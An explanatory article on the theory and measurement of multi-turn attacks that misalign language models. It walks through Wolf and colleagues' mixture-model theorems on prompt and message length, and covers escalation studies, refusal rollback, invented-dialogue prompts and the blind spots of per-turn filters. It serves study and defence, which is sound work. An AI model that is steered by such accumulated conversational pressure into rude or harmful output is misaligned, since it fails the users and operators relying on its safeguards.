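# How a conversation of short messages can misalign a language model

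## What does it mean to misalign a model through conversation?

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions helpfully and avoid behaviour such as insulting people or explaining how to make a weapon. Researchers call this further training "alignment". It makes the unwanted behaviour rare but doesn't necessarily remove it, and users have found many ways to bring it back through what they write.

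Much of the research on this problem studies attacks made in a single message, but a user can also spread an attack over several messages, none of which looks remarkable alone. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under stated assumptions about the model, a user can misalign it in conversation even when the length of each message is limited. How tight the limit can be depends on several things, including the length of the model's replies. "Misalign" has an exact meaning in the theorem, narrower than the everyday one.

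### One growing text

From the text so far, a model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software around it usually draws one at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Software joins all the messages into one string, with markers that show who is speaking, and the model continues the string where its next reply should begin.

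Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and ordinary use does not change them. Only text passes from one turn (a user message and the model's reply) to the next. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". The same is true of Claude. A programmer normally sends the full conversation with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The model still processes the earlier text, and OpenAI bills every earlier token again as input.

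Suppose a shop has trained its support assistant to stay polite. When a customer sends a tenth message, the model receives the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), the nine earlier messages, its own nine replies and the new message. Whether its tenth reply is polite depends on all of that text, so a customer who wants a rude reply can use all ten messages to try to get one.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and developers call this limit the context window. For Anthropic's current models it is one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. When a conversation nears the limit, the model may no longer receive the full history, because some chat websites drop the oldest messages first and some services replace early turns with a summary. A conversation of a few dozen short messages stays well below the limit. If each message ran to 50 tokens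 and each reply to 200, it would take about 4,000 turns to fill a one-million-token window.

Even in a short conversation, the history can contain text that the user didn't write and can't read, because many current models write out some reasoning before they reply. Newer Claude models by default keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the text they read, while the service removes it for most older ones. OpenAI by default returns reasoning to the programmer in encrypted form. The notation of the 2023 theorem has no symbol for this reasoning.

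### Scoring politeness

Wolf and colleagues start from a scoring function B for one kind of behaviour, here politeness. It takes a sentence and returns a number between −1 (very rude) and +1 (very polite). Since a model can produce many different sentences at any point, they average: the expected behaviour score is the mean of B over all the sentences the model might produce next, each weighted by its probability. For a model with distribution P that has just read a history h,

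B_P(h) = E[B(s)], where s is a random sentence from P(· | h).

The vertical bar means "given". A model is aligned for politeness if this number is close to +1 when no adversarial text comes before the reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's assistant produces only two sorts of sentence: polite ones that score +0.9 and rude ones that score −0.8. With no history, 1% of its sentences are rude. Its expected score is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.8, or about 0.88. Now suppose that after a certain conversation 95% of its sentences would be rude. The expected score given that history is 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.8, which is −0.715. The weights are identical in the two calculations. Only h differs. (Why a history should shift the percentages at all is a matter for the theory's central assumption, that the model behaves like a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source of text.)

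Wolf and colleagues define misalignment relative to a negative number γ. They call a model γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every margin ε above zero, however small, some text lowers the model's expected score below γ + ε. Suppose γ = −0.8. The conversation just described lowers the expected score to −0.715, which is enough for ε = 0.1, where the threshold is −0.7. For ε = 0.05 the threshold is −0.75, so the customer would need a different or longer history.

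This definition is demanding because a single insult does not meet it. At a 1% rate, the assistant will eventually be rude to somebody without provocation, and it still counts as aligned. The definition is weaker in another respect, since a misaligning text only has to exist, whether or not a person could find it. The misalignment is also limited to the conversation. If the customer opens a new chat, the history is empty and the expected score returns to 0.88.

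The function B also takes only the model's sentence as input, so an insult that the customer requested as a joke scores the same as an unprovoked one. Wolf and colleagues' guarantee covers only the next sentence, so it would not cover a reply that opened courteously and turned abusive in its second paragraph. To address this, they suggest scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the numerical values in their bounds. They also assume that every sentence has a true score, but concede that real scoring is more ambiguous.

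In practice, tests replace the true score with grades from a judge, which can be a person or a second model. One of the judges in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) is a model told to mark a reply as rude if it is insulting, contemptuous, mocking or belittling, and to record harmful assistance separately. A firm or blunt refusal does not count as rude. The judge answers yes or no, whereas the theory uses a scale, but the share of "yes" answers over many replies is a usable estimate of how the model behaves given a conversation history.

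### Who writes what

The formal setting is a sequence

q1, a1, q2, a2, …, qn, an, q(n+1),

in which each q is a user message and each a is the model's reply to it. The last message has no reply yet. That reply, a(n+1), will be a random draw from P(· | q1, a1, …, qn, an, q(n+1)), and its expected score decides whether the conversation has misaligned the model. Wolf and colleagues measure length in sentences, so |q3| = 4 means that the third message is four sentences long.

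The user writes every q but no a, and can wait for each reply before writing the next q. Because the replies are random, the same opening message can lead to different histories, so a guarantee about conversations can hold only with some probability, which the theorem's formula includes as a separate term. The replies along the way need not be bad. In *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for conversations that lead a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that early turns often just set a context or a cooperative tone.

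In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker reads only the model's replies and has no access to its weights, probabilities, internal states, safety filters or system prompt. The customer in the shop example therefore cannot watch the expected score fall from 0.88 towards −0.8. The customer sees one reply at a time, a sentence or a paragraph drawn from a hidden distribution, and has to guess from these replies whether the expected score is falling. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of multi-turn attacks, also treats this kind of access as the default, though some attacks it covers use signals from inside the model as well.

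*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the shop example by asking GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user. The model complied 19% of the time when asked directly, and 100% of the time when it had agreed to a milder insult one turn earlier. If an insult scores −1 and anything else scores +1, that extra turn of a few words lowered the expected score from 0.62 to −1. These figures come from one model and one wording, and an insult on request is a very mild form of unwanted behaviour. But *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect also occurs in newer models and with more serious requests. Across three newer reasoning models, compliance with requests for drug synthesis rose from 47% to 83% when the model had already agreed to an earlier request.

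### The limit on each message

Wolf and colleagues also show that their method needs more text to misalign a model as the ill-behaved share of the model shrinks. They therefore suggest that limits on prompt length "may serve as guardrails in theory". For example, if it takes twelve sentences of the right kind to make the shop's assistant rude and the message box accepts only four, no single message will be long enough.

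A customer can try to get around such a limit by spreading the sentences over several messages. Three messages of four sentences also make twelve, and the model reads them all before its next reply. But it also reads its own earlier replies, and if those are polite, they counteract the customer's messages, so twelve sentences may no longer be enough. The theorem addresses whether the customer can make up the difference with more four-sentence messages. If so, a per-turn limit delays the attack but does little to prevent it.

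A cap on the number of turns limits how many messages the history can hold, but not how long each message can be. In February 2023 Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per session and fifty per day, saying that very long chats could "confuse" the underlying model. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* also explains that the service clears the context at the end of each session. To limit the total text a user can give the model, an operator needs to cap both the number of turns and the length of each message. Five turns of four sentences add up to twenty sentences, but with only one of these caps, the total can grow until it fills the context window.

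Like a per-turn limit, a filter that checks one message at a time rests on the assumption that a short, innocent-looking message can do little. Such filters are common partly because they cost less to run. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that checks only the latest user message, and its documentation lists lower cost and better performance in long conversations as benefits. Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail*, an add-on for website software, also checks only the latest message by default. A site owner can have it scan every message in the history, but it then stops the chat only if an individual message is objectionable, which doesn't help when none is. Other products use the complete chat history to judge whether a message is unsafe, as the Granite Guardian filter does in IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*.

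Li and colleagues sort safety mechanisms by whether they observe the current turn, the full session, or several sessions. In the polite assistant example, a turn-level filter on the customer's messages would classify all ten as harmless. A turn-level filter on the replies would catch the rude sentence but couldn't identify why the assistant wrote it.

### Four situations that look alike

People use "conversation attack" loosely, and test results are hard to compare unless one knows which of the following situations produced them.

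| Situation | Text before the scored reply | Author of the model's earlier lines | Effect of a per-turn limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long prompt | A single message | No earlier lines | Caps everything the user can write |
| Real conversation | Several messages and replies | The model | Caps each message, leaves the total open |
| Invented dialogue in one prompt | A single message laid out as several turns | The user | Caps the whole invented dialogue |
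| Repeated attempts in fresh chats | A single message, new each time | No earlier lines | Caps each attempt, leaves the number open |

A customer who sends one long prompt controls every word before the reply except the system prompt. This is the simplest case to analyse, and Wolf and colleagues prove their main theorem for it before extending the result to conversations.

A customer can paste in an invented dialogue in which the assistant is already being rude. It may look the same on the page as a real conversation, but it is formally a single message, q1, so the results for single prompts apply to it. There are no polite replies to overcome, because the customer wrote the assistant's side too. The model may also be able to distinguish it from a real conversation, because the pasted exchange sits inside the markers for a single user message. A programmer with direct access to a model can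 sometimes supply invented replies without pasting them into a user message. Anthropic's guide notes that the earlier replies in a request need not have come from Claude. A customer typing into the shop's website can't do this. The theorem about conversations concerns replies that the model itself generated.

Repeated attempts in fresh chats do not misalign a model in the sense defined above. If the customer opens a hundred new chats with the assistant that is rude 1% of the time, and gets one sentence from each, the chance of at least one rude sentence is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The expected score in each chat is still 0.88. A test that counts a success whenever any attempt works would probably report that the attack succeeded, but it would be measuring persistence. Li and colleagues stress this distinction, and Zhang and colleagues budget for retries and restarts separately from turns.

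Real attack programs make this distinction less clear. Many hold a genuine conversation with the model, but when a reply doesn't help the attack, they go back to an earlier turn and try a different message. The model did write every reply in the successful run, but the attacker has discarded the replies that didn't suit. In the shop example, this would be like a customer deleting each polite refusal until a less polite reply appears, then continuing from that one.

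## Why does earlier text change what the model says next?

In the earlier example, the shop assistant's share of rude sentences rose from 1% to 95%, even though its weights stayed fixed during the conversation. Wolf and colleagues explain such shifts with a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They treat the model as a blend of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved, and everything in the conversation as evidence about which source is producing the text.

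### A blend of two writers

Suppose two writers invent transcripts of chats at the shop, one with a polite assistant and the other with a rude one. A random draw decides who writes each whole transcript, including the customer's lines, and it picks the second writer one time in a thousand. Someone reading from the top doesn't know who wrote the transcript, but can guess better with every line, and a better guess about the writer helps them predict the next line better.

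In the theory, a language model predicts text as that reader would. Its probability for any text is

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text).

P₋ is the ill-behaved component (the rude writer), P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the prior weight, the share of P₋ before the model has read anything. The equation requires only that the model's probabilities equal those the lottery would produce, and no lottery takes place inside the model.

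The equation covers whole texts, so the lottery picks one writer for each text. If it ran again before every sentence, a rude line would not be evidence about who writes the next one, and the rude writer's share would stay at one in a thousand throughout the conversation.

The equation by itself assumes very little. Training text comes from many sources, so Wolf and colleagues write the model as a weighted sum over sources, sort the sources into two groups and add up each group. Even a split into two identical halves would satisfy the equation. They also make two stronger assumptions. First, the expected behaviour score of P₋ must be at most γ, a negative number, after every possible text, so the rude writer stays rude however polite the earlier text is. Second, the two components must remain distinguishable, in a sense defined below. Whether real models contain such a component is an empirical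 question.

### Each sentence adds evidence

Suppose the model has read a history h. The chance that the lottery picked P₋ and that P₋ then produced h is αP₋(h). For the other writer it is (1 − α)P₊(h). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the first number by the sum of both:

w(h) = αP₋(h) / [αP₋(h) + (1 − α)P₊(h)].

This is the current weight of the ill-behaved component. To get the probability of the next sentence s, divide P(h followed by s) by P(h). The result is

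P(s | h) = w(h) P₋(s | h) + (1 − w(h)) P₊(s | h),

which is the original mixture with w(h) in place of α. So the prior weight determines how the assistant behaves when a chat opens, and after that the history can move the weight a long way in either direction.

The arithmetic is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of P₋'s current weight divided by P₊'s. (All logarithms here are natural.) The products of probabilities turn into a sum:

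log [w(h) / (1 − w(h))] = log [α / (1 − α)] + Σ log [P₋(sᵢ | earlier text) / P₊(sᵢ | earlier text)].

Each sentence sᵢ in the history adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds. A sentence that is 7.4 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊ adds 2, one that is 7.4 times as likely under P₊ as under P₋ subtracts 2, and one that is equally likely under both leaves the log-odds unchanged.

A message shifts the weights when it appears more often in one writer's transcripts than in the other's, however alarming or mild it looks. If a customer types in capitals that the delivery was a disgrace, the weights may stay the same, because furious customers may turn up equally often in both writers' transcripts. A mild, friendly remark could shift the weights a good deal if it occurs mostly in transcripts where the assistant goes on to mock people. A filter that grades messages by how hostile or dangerous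 they sound therefore doesn't measure how much they influence the model.

For example, suppose α is 0.001, every sentence in the customer's prompt adds 2 to the sum, and each writer uses only polite or only rude sentences. As before, polite sentences score +0.9 and rude ones −0.8.

| Sentences read | Log-odds | Current weight of P₋ | Expected behaviour score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
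| 1 | −4.9 | 0.007 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −2.9 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.75 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.96 | −0.73 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 0.99 | −0.79 |

Each sentence adds the same amount of evidence, but the first two together lower the expected score by less than 0.1, while the fourth lowers it by almost 0.8. A plot of the score against prompt length forms a reversed S. Wolf and colleagues place the middle of the drop at about log(1/α)/β sentences, where β is the evidence per sentence. In this example, the midpoint is 3.5 sentences. Someone watching only the assistant's behaviour would notice little change during the first half of the prompt, even though the log-odds were rising steadily.

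The table covers a single prompt. In a conversation the model's polite replies enter the same sum, usually with a negative sign.

### The theorem for a single prompt

In the toy example every sentence adds exactly 2, which is more regular than any real text. Wolf and colleagues need only an average. They call P₋ β-distinguishable from P₊ if, after any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the next sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β to the log-odds on average. (This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

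The condition has to hold at every prompt length. If the two writers differed only in their opening greeting, that greeting might add 2 to the log-odds, but no later sentence would add anything. The log-odds would stay at −4.9, and the rude writer's weight would remain below 1% however long the prompt was.

Theorem 1 takes a model that is a mixture with α above zero, whose ill-behaved component is β-distinguishable from the other and never has an expected score above γ. For every margin ε above zero, it guarantees a prompt of

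(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that lowers the model's expected score below γ + ε. With the toy values and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (6.9 + 2.3 + 1.4)/2 = 5.3, so six sentences are sure to be enough. The table shows that five would do, since −0.73 is already below the threshold of −0.7. The theorem promises an upper limit on the length needed, and shorter prompts may work.

The proof begins by showing that a suitable prompt exists. If we draw k sentences in succession from P₋, each adds more than β on average to ln(P₋/P₊), so the whole sequence adds more than kβ on average. An average can't be higher than every value that goes into it, so at least one sequence s adds more than kβ. For that sequence, the ratio P₊(s)/P₋(s) is less than e^(−kβ), which we can make as small as we like by choosing a large enough k.

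A small ratio forces the weights to shift. From the formula for the current weight,

1 − w(s) ≤ [(1 − α)/α] × P₊(s)/P₋(s).

The well-behaved component's share therefore shrinks in proportion to the ratio. The factor in front of the ratio is large when α is small, so a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt.

The behaviour then follows from the weights. If B₋(s) and B₊(s) are the two components' expected scores after s, the model's expected score is w(s)B₋(s) + (1 − w(s))B₊(s). This differs from B₋(s) by (1 − w(s))(B₊(s) − B₋(s)). Scores lie between −1 and +1, so the difference is at most 2(1 − w(s)). Wolf and colleagues reach the same bound with a longer argument that compares the probabilities of every possible next sentence. They then choose a prompt long enough to push the ratio below αε/4, which brings the model's expected score within ε of B₋(s). Since B₋(s) is at most γ, the theorem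 follows. The length in the formula is log(4/(αε))/β.

Reducing α is a weak defence because the required prompt length depends on α only through its logarithm. If further training cut the rude writer's share from one in a thousand to one in a million, the toy prompt would need about three and a half more sentences. Halving β would double the required length. The theorem stops applying to the model only if α = 0, which means the behaviour has been removed completely.

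Theorem 1 shows that a working prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues also show that a prompt drawn at random from P₋ will probably work if it is at least twice the length in Theorem 1 and long enough to even out the variation between sentences. They concede that nobody can draw from the true P₋ of a real model. A user doesn't have to, since any text with a high enough likelihood ratio has the same effect.

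### Learning from the prompt

The theorem adapts an older idea about a harmless ability called in-context learning, in which a large language model can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given one line that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and another that pairs Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", GPT-3 completes a line about Marie Curie with "Polish".

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model infers a hidden "concept" behind the examples in its prompt, such as the pattern of a short biography. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way. In their setting, each training document is generated from one concept by a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a word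 at each step. A prompt made of examples is unlike these documents, because real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name.

Xie and colleagues proved that the model still settles on the right concept as the number of examples grows without limit, provided each example carries more evidence about the concept than the odd format removes. This requirement is an early form of the distinguishability condition. They also trained small models on artificial data of this kind. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data.

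*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives a prompt length by proving a result for a finite number of examples, which a result about infinitely many examples can't do. All three researchers also co-wrote the paper that proved the misalignment theorem. They proved that, for any mixture of tasks that meets some mild conditions, the likelihood of the prompt under a wrong task, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The proof still works when answers in the examples are randomly flipped. Wies and colleagues conclude that the prompt mainly identifies a task the model has already learned.

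The same mathematics applies whether the hidden source is "short biographies" or "rude assistants", except for one assumption. Wies and colleagues require successive examples to be almost independent of each other, which is reasonable for a list of examples but unrealistic for a conversation, where each message responds to the previous one. Wolf and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining distinguishability given all the preceding text.

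### Do real models update this way?

These are theorems about idealised models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of causal learning, cautions that Xie and colleagues' result doesn't establish that models perform Bayesian inference on arbitrary natural-language prompts. The paper also describes small models that come close to exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks. Large models trained on the internet are harder to assess because the correct Bayesian answer is often unclear, as *Position* (2026) notes in arguing for Bayesian control of AI agents.

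One way round this is to fit the log-odds equation to a model's behaviour and see how well it predicts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) does this with three small chat models, mainly Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers filled the history with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions in a persona, such as a narcissist. Then they measured the probability that the next answer would fit the same persona. As the number of exchanges grew, this probability followed an S-curve like the one in the toy example, rising slowly, then suddenly, then levelling off. Across five personas, the average correlation between the equation's predictions and the measured probabilities was 0.98.

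The 0.98 figure makes the theory look slightly better than it is. The researchers also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from the persona, which shifted the log-odds by a constant, as a change in α would. The figure comes from predicting results at push strengths they had left out of the fit, so it doesn't show that the equation could predict results for a new persona. The equation fits averages over many prompts better than individual ones, which makes it more useful for estimating how often a type of history works than for predicting a particular chat. The researchers supplied the assistant's earlier answers, so the model couldn't pull the weights back by replying politely.

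Bigelow and colleagues had to change one part of the equation because evidence in their data grew more slowly than the number of examples, roughly as that number raised to a power below one. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models learn the structure of a graph from the prompt, also uses a slowing curve with a tipping point. Strictly read, β-distinguishability rules out such a curve, because each later sentence adds less evidence. But Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that their method still works if the evidence per sentence fades slowly enough for the total to keep growing without limit, and only the number of sentences needed changes. If n sentences in the toy example added 2√n in total instead of 2n, the customer would need 25 sentences instead of five to bring the rude writer's weight to 0.96.

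Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, ran an experiment more relevant to alignment. They used further training to suppress a capability in models trained on synthetic data, then tried to restore it with examples in the prompt. A Bayesian formula accurately predicted when the behaviour would return, both in these models and in ordinary instruction-trained ones. We would expect this if such training lowers α without removing P₋.

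Other tests show that models don't obey Bayes' rule exactly. A common one shuffles evidence whose order carries no information, such as a list of coin flips, which should leave the prediction unchanged. The order of sentences in a real conversation does carry information, so the mixture theory allows order to matter there. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail this test and measure how much worse their predictions are as a result. After 256 coin-like observations, the log loss of the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than an exact Bayesian's, and that of the 14-billion version was 0.011 bits higher. (Predicting a fair coin gives a log loss of one bit.) To get these figures, the researchers first blended a small uniform guess into the model's predictions, which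 guards against extreme errors.

The errors can be larger when the evidence comes as an argument. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models were roughly Bayesian by default, but their probability of convicting fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule didn't eliminate this drop.

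*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) is the test most like a conversation, because it gave seven open models evidence one turn at a time. In one task, the model read 50 film ratings by an unknown user, who belonged to one of four known types, and had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. This is the mixture setting with four components instead of two, and with a known right answer. The larger models identified the type better, but their predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian ones. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with Bayes' rule and 100 is the worst possible score, the smallest Llama model scored 61 for identifying the type and 28 for predicting the rating, while the largest scored 45 and 53.

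In a true mixture this couldn't happen so easily, because the weights fix the predictions, as the last step in the proof of Theorem 1 shows. The finding is evidence against a literal reading of the theory, but it isn't decisive. The exact calculation used the full rating tables, while the models were given only each type's average ratings. Samanta and colleagues also measured the models' beliefs about the type with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answer to a question about the user may not match what drives its predictions. In a simpler task with coin flips, the models mostly moved in the right direction, but smaller ones stayed too close to even odds and larger ones often went too far.

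Reasoning before answering removes much of the error. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify invented proteins from a series of experiments. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs strayed far from the exact answer after only a few results. With reasoning, recent models came close to it on the simpler version of the task, and Google's Gemma-4-31B did as well as an ideal Bayesian experimenter. These models were given a probability problem with the prior and the likelihoods written out. Theorem 1 concerns which sentence a model is likely to write next, and customers don't ask the shop's assistant to calculate the probability that it is in a rude transcript. A model's result on the protein test therefore doesn't show whether it is a mixture of P₋ and P₊, or whether it would turn rude along the predicted curve.

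## How much must the user write, and can it be split into short messages?

Suppose the shop's message box accepts at most two sentences. In the earlier example, the customer needed five sentences, each adding 2 to the log-odds, to bring the rude writer's weight to 0.96, so one message is no longer enough. The customer can send several, but the assistant's replies in between also affect the weight. Suppose each reply is a one-sentence polite refusal that subtracts 3 from the log-odds.

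The log-odds start at −6.9, as before. A full message from the customer now adds 4 and the refusal subtracts 3, so the log-odds rise by 1 per turn.

| Message | Log-odds after the message | Current weight of P₋ | Expected score of the reply | Log-odds after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.9 | 0.05 | 0.81 | −5.9 |
| 2 | −1.9 | 0.13 | 0.68 | −4.9 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 0.29 | 0.41 | −3.9 |
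| 4 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.01 | −2.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.75 | −0.37 | −1.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.89 | −0.61 | −0.9 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 0.96 | −0.73 | |

The seventh message brings the weight to 0.96. By then the customer has written 14 sentences instead of five, because the six refusals subtracted 18 in total and the customer needed nine extra sentences to offset that.

If the box accepts only one sentence, each message adds 2 to the log-odds and each refusal subtracts 3. The log-odds are −4.9 after the first message, −5.9 after the second and −6.9 after the third, so the customer gets further from the goal by continuing. While the assistant keeps refusing, the weight never exceeds 0.007, its value after the first message. The assistant could still turn rude by chance at any turn, but that chance shrinks so fast that it totals only about 1.2% over a conversation of unlimited length.

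The threshold in this example is 1.5 sentences, the amount of text that cancels one refusal. Extra turns don't help if each message is shorter than that. Once messages exceed the threshold, a larger box reduces the total amount the customer must write, since there are fewer refusals to make up for. With three sentences per message, the customer would need three messages, or nine sentences.

The customer would find it hard to get six refusals in a row. After the fourth message the assistant would be rude about half the time, and in the mixture model fewer than 1% of such conversations would contain all six.

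### The theorem for conversations

Theorem 3 of Wolf and colleagues covers conversations in which neither the user's sentences nor the model's replies carry a fixed amount of evidence. The conversation has n complete turns and then one more message, and the theorem concerns the reply to that last message. Under the assumptions described below, there are messages that lower the expected score of that reply below γ + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their total length is

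(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + Σ [(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ)] + n

sentences, where the sum runs over the n replies and |aᵢ| is the length of reply i. No message needs to be longer than

(β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ) + (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/(nβ) + 1

sentences.

The expression with log 1/α is the length that Theorem 1 gives for a single prompt. The user has to write that much either way, and in a conversation each of the n messages contains 1/n of it. The rest of the two formulas accounts for the effect of the model's replies, which Wolf and colleagues call "misaligning resistance".

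The strength of this resistance, β′, is the most that one sentence of a well-behaved reply adds, on average, to the log-odds in favour of P₊. A reply of |a| sentences subtracts at most β′|a| on average from the user's total. Each of the user's sentences adds β, so (β′/β)|a| of them are enough to cancel an average reply. In the shop example, β′ is 3, β is 2 and each refusal is one sentence long, which gives the 1.5 sentences found above.

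Replies are random, though, and some will be firmer than average. To limit how much firmer, Wolf and colleagues assume that P₊ is σ-similar to P₋. This means that when P₊ writes k sentences after any history, their log-likelihood ratio has a variance below kσ². The variance grows in proportion to k when sentences are independent, which is the case that inspired the definition. The square-root term is a reserve the user needs for unusually firm replies. It grows as σ increases or as δ, the accepted risk of failure, decreases. In the shop example every refusal subtracts exactly 3, so σ is zero and the customer needs no reserve.

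The remaining "+ 1" comes from a stronger form of distinguishability. For a single prompt, the two writers only need to remain distinguishable after text that P₋ wrote. But a conversation also contains polite replies, after which the two writers might continue in much the same way for a while. Wolf and colleagues therefore assume that the two writers are distinguishable after any history whose last sentence scores below zero. The user meets this condition by starting each new message with such a sentence, which would be a rude one in the shop example. Wolf and colleagues also assume that P₋ is always more likely than P₊ to write a negative sentence, so the opening sentence can't undo the user's progress, though the theorem doesn't count it as adding to that progress.

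Every message in Theorem 3's construction except the first contains a sentence that is itself an example of the bad behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a conversation can misalign the model when each message looks innocent, which is a case people often worry about.

### The proof, one turn at a time

The proof tracks the logarithm of the ratio P₋(conversation so far) / P₊(conversation so far). By the chain rule of probability, this is the sum from the log-odds equation without the prior, with one term for each message and one for each reply. Messages raise the sum, well-behaved replies lower it, and the proof bounds each kind of change separately. It then combines these bounds by induction, showing that the resulting bound holds after the first message and that, if it holds after message k, it also holds after message k + 1.

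The first message is a short prompt of the kind Theorem 1 provides, which raises the sum by more than β|q₁|.

Later messages work the same way. The user adds one negative sentence after any reply from the model, and text drawn from P₋ then again gains more than β per sentence on average. So a suitable next message exists for every possible history. The user doesn't have to predict the reply, but the right message may depend on it, so the theorem doesn't provide a fixed script that works in every conversation.

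The bound on replies is probabilistic. Wolf and colleagues treat each reply as if P₊ had written it, since the replies of an aligned model most likely come from there. Let R be the amount that a reply of |a| sentences subtracts from the sum. Its mean is at most β′|a| and its variance is below σ²|a|. (The bound on the mean applies when the preceding message ended with a negative sentence, and the proof takes for granted that it did.)

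Cantelli's inequality then limits how often R can be much larger than its mean. For any random quantity with variance V, whatever the shape of its distribution, the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most V/(V + t²). Wolf and colleagues drop V from the denominator, which makes the bound slightly weaker and easier to solve. If the user accepts a failure probability of δ′ for this reply, the condition becomes

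σ²|a|/t² = δ′, so t = σ√(|a|/δ′).

With probability at least 1 − δ′, then, the reply subtracts no more than β′|a| + σ√(|a|/δ′).

The guarantee fails if any of the n replies exceeds its allowance. The probability that all of them stay within it is at least (1 − δ′)ⁿ, which is never less than 1 − nδ′. Wolf and colleagues therefore set δ′ to δ/n. In a five-turn conversation with a total risk of 10%, each reply gets a risk of 2%, and the probability that all five stay within their allowances is at least 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. Replacing δ′ with δ/n turns √(|a|/δ′) into √(n|a|/δ), the square root in the theorem.

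The proof ends like the proof of Theorem 1. The user writes enough to cover all n allowances and still push P₊/P₋ below αε/4. Solving for the total number of sentences gives the first formula, and dividing the fixed part evenly among the n messages gives the second.

The shop example provides a check. With six refusals, no reserve, no opening sentences and a margin of ε = 0.1, the total is 5.3 + 6 × 1.5 = 14.3 sentences. So 15 sentences are sure to be enough, and the table above shows that 14 are enough in this example.

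### What the measured values give

Wolf and colleagues estimated β, β′ and σ² with Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. They used the unmodified model for P₊. For P₋, they used a copy trained further on statements that display the opposite of agreeableness, the desired behaviour in this case. They got β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50. A β of 20 corresponds to a sentence that is almost 500 million times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, compared with 7.4 times in the shop example.

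They put log(1/α) between 18 and 30. If it is 30, the better-aligned end of the range, and ε and δ are both 0.1, a single prompt needs (30 + 2.3 + 1.4)/20, or about 1.7 sentences. In a five-turn conversation with two-sentence replies, each message needs about 7.9 sentences. Five turns is plausible, since *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a pool of 7,525 automated multi-turn attacks, each capped at eight turns, in which the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average.

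| What the text in each message is for | Formula | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelling an average reply | (β′/β)\|a\| | 3.0 |
| Reserve for an unusually firm reply | (σ/β)√(n\|a\|/δ) | 3.5 |
| Share of the single-prompt length | (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/(nβ) | 0.3 |
| Opening negative sentence | 1 | 1.0 |

Five such messages contain about 39 sentences, more than twenty times the length of the single prompt. Nearly all of the extra text is needed because of the replies. Starting with a better-aligned model makes little difference, since raising log(1/α) from 18 to 30 adds only about an eighth of a sentence to each message.

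The formula also slightly overestimates how much the user must write in each message. It divides the total by five, the number of complete turns, but the proof counts the sixth message that follows them as part of the misaligning text. If all six messages share the 39 sentences, each needs about 6.6 sentences.

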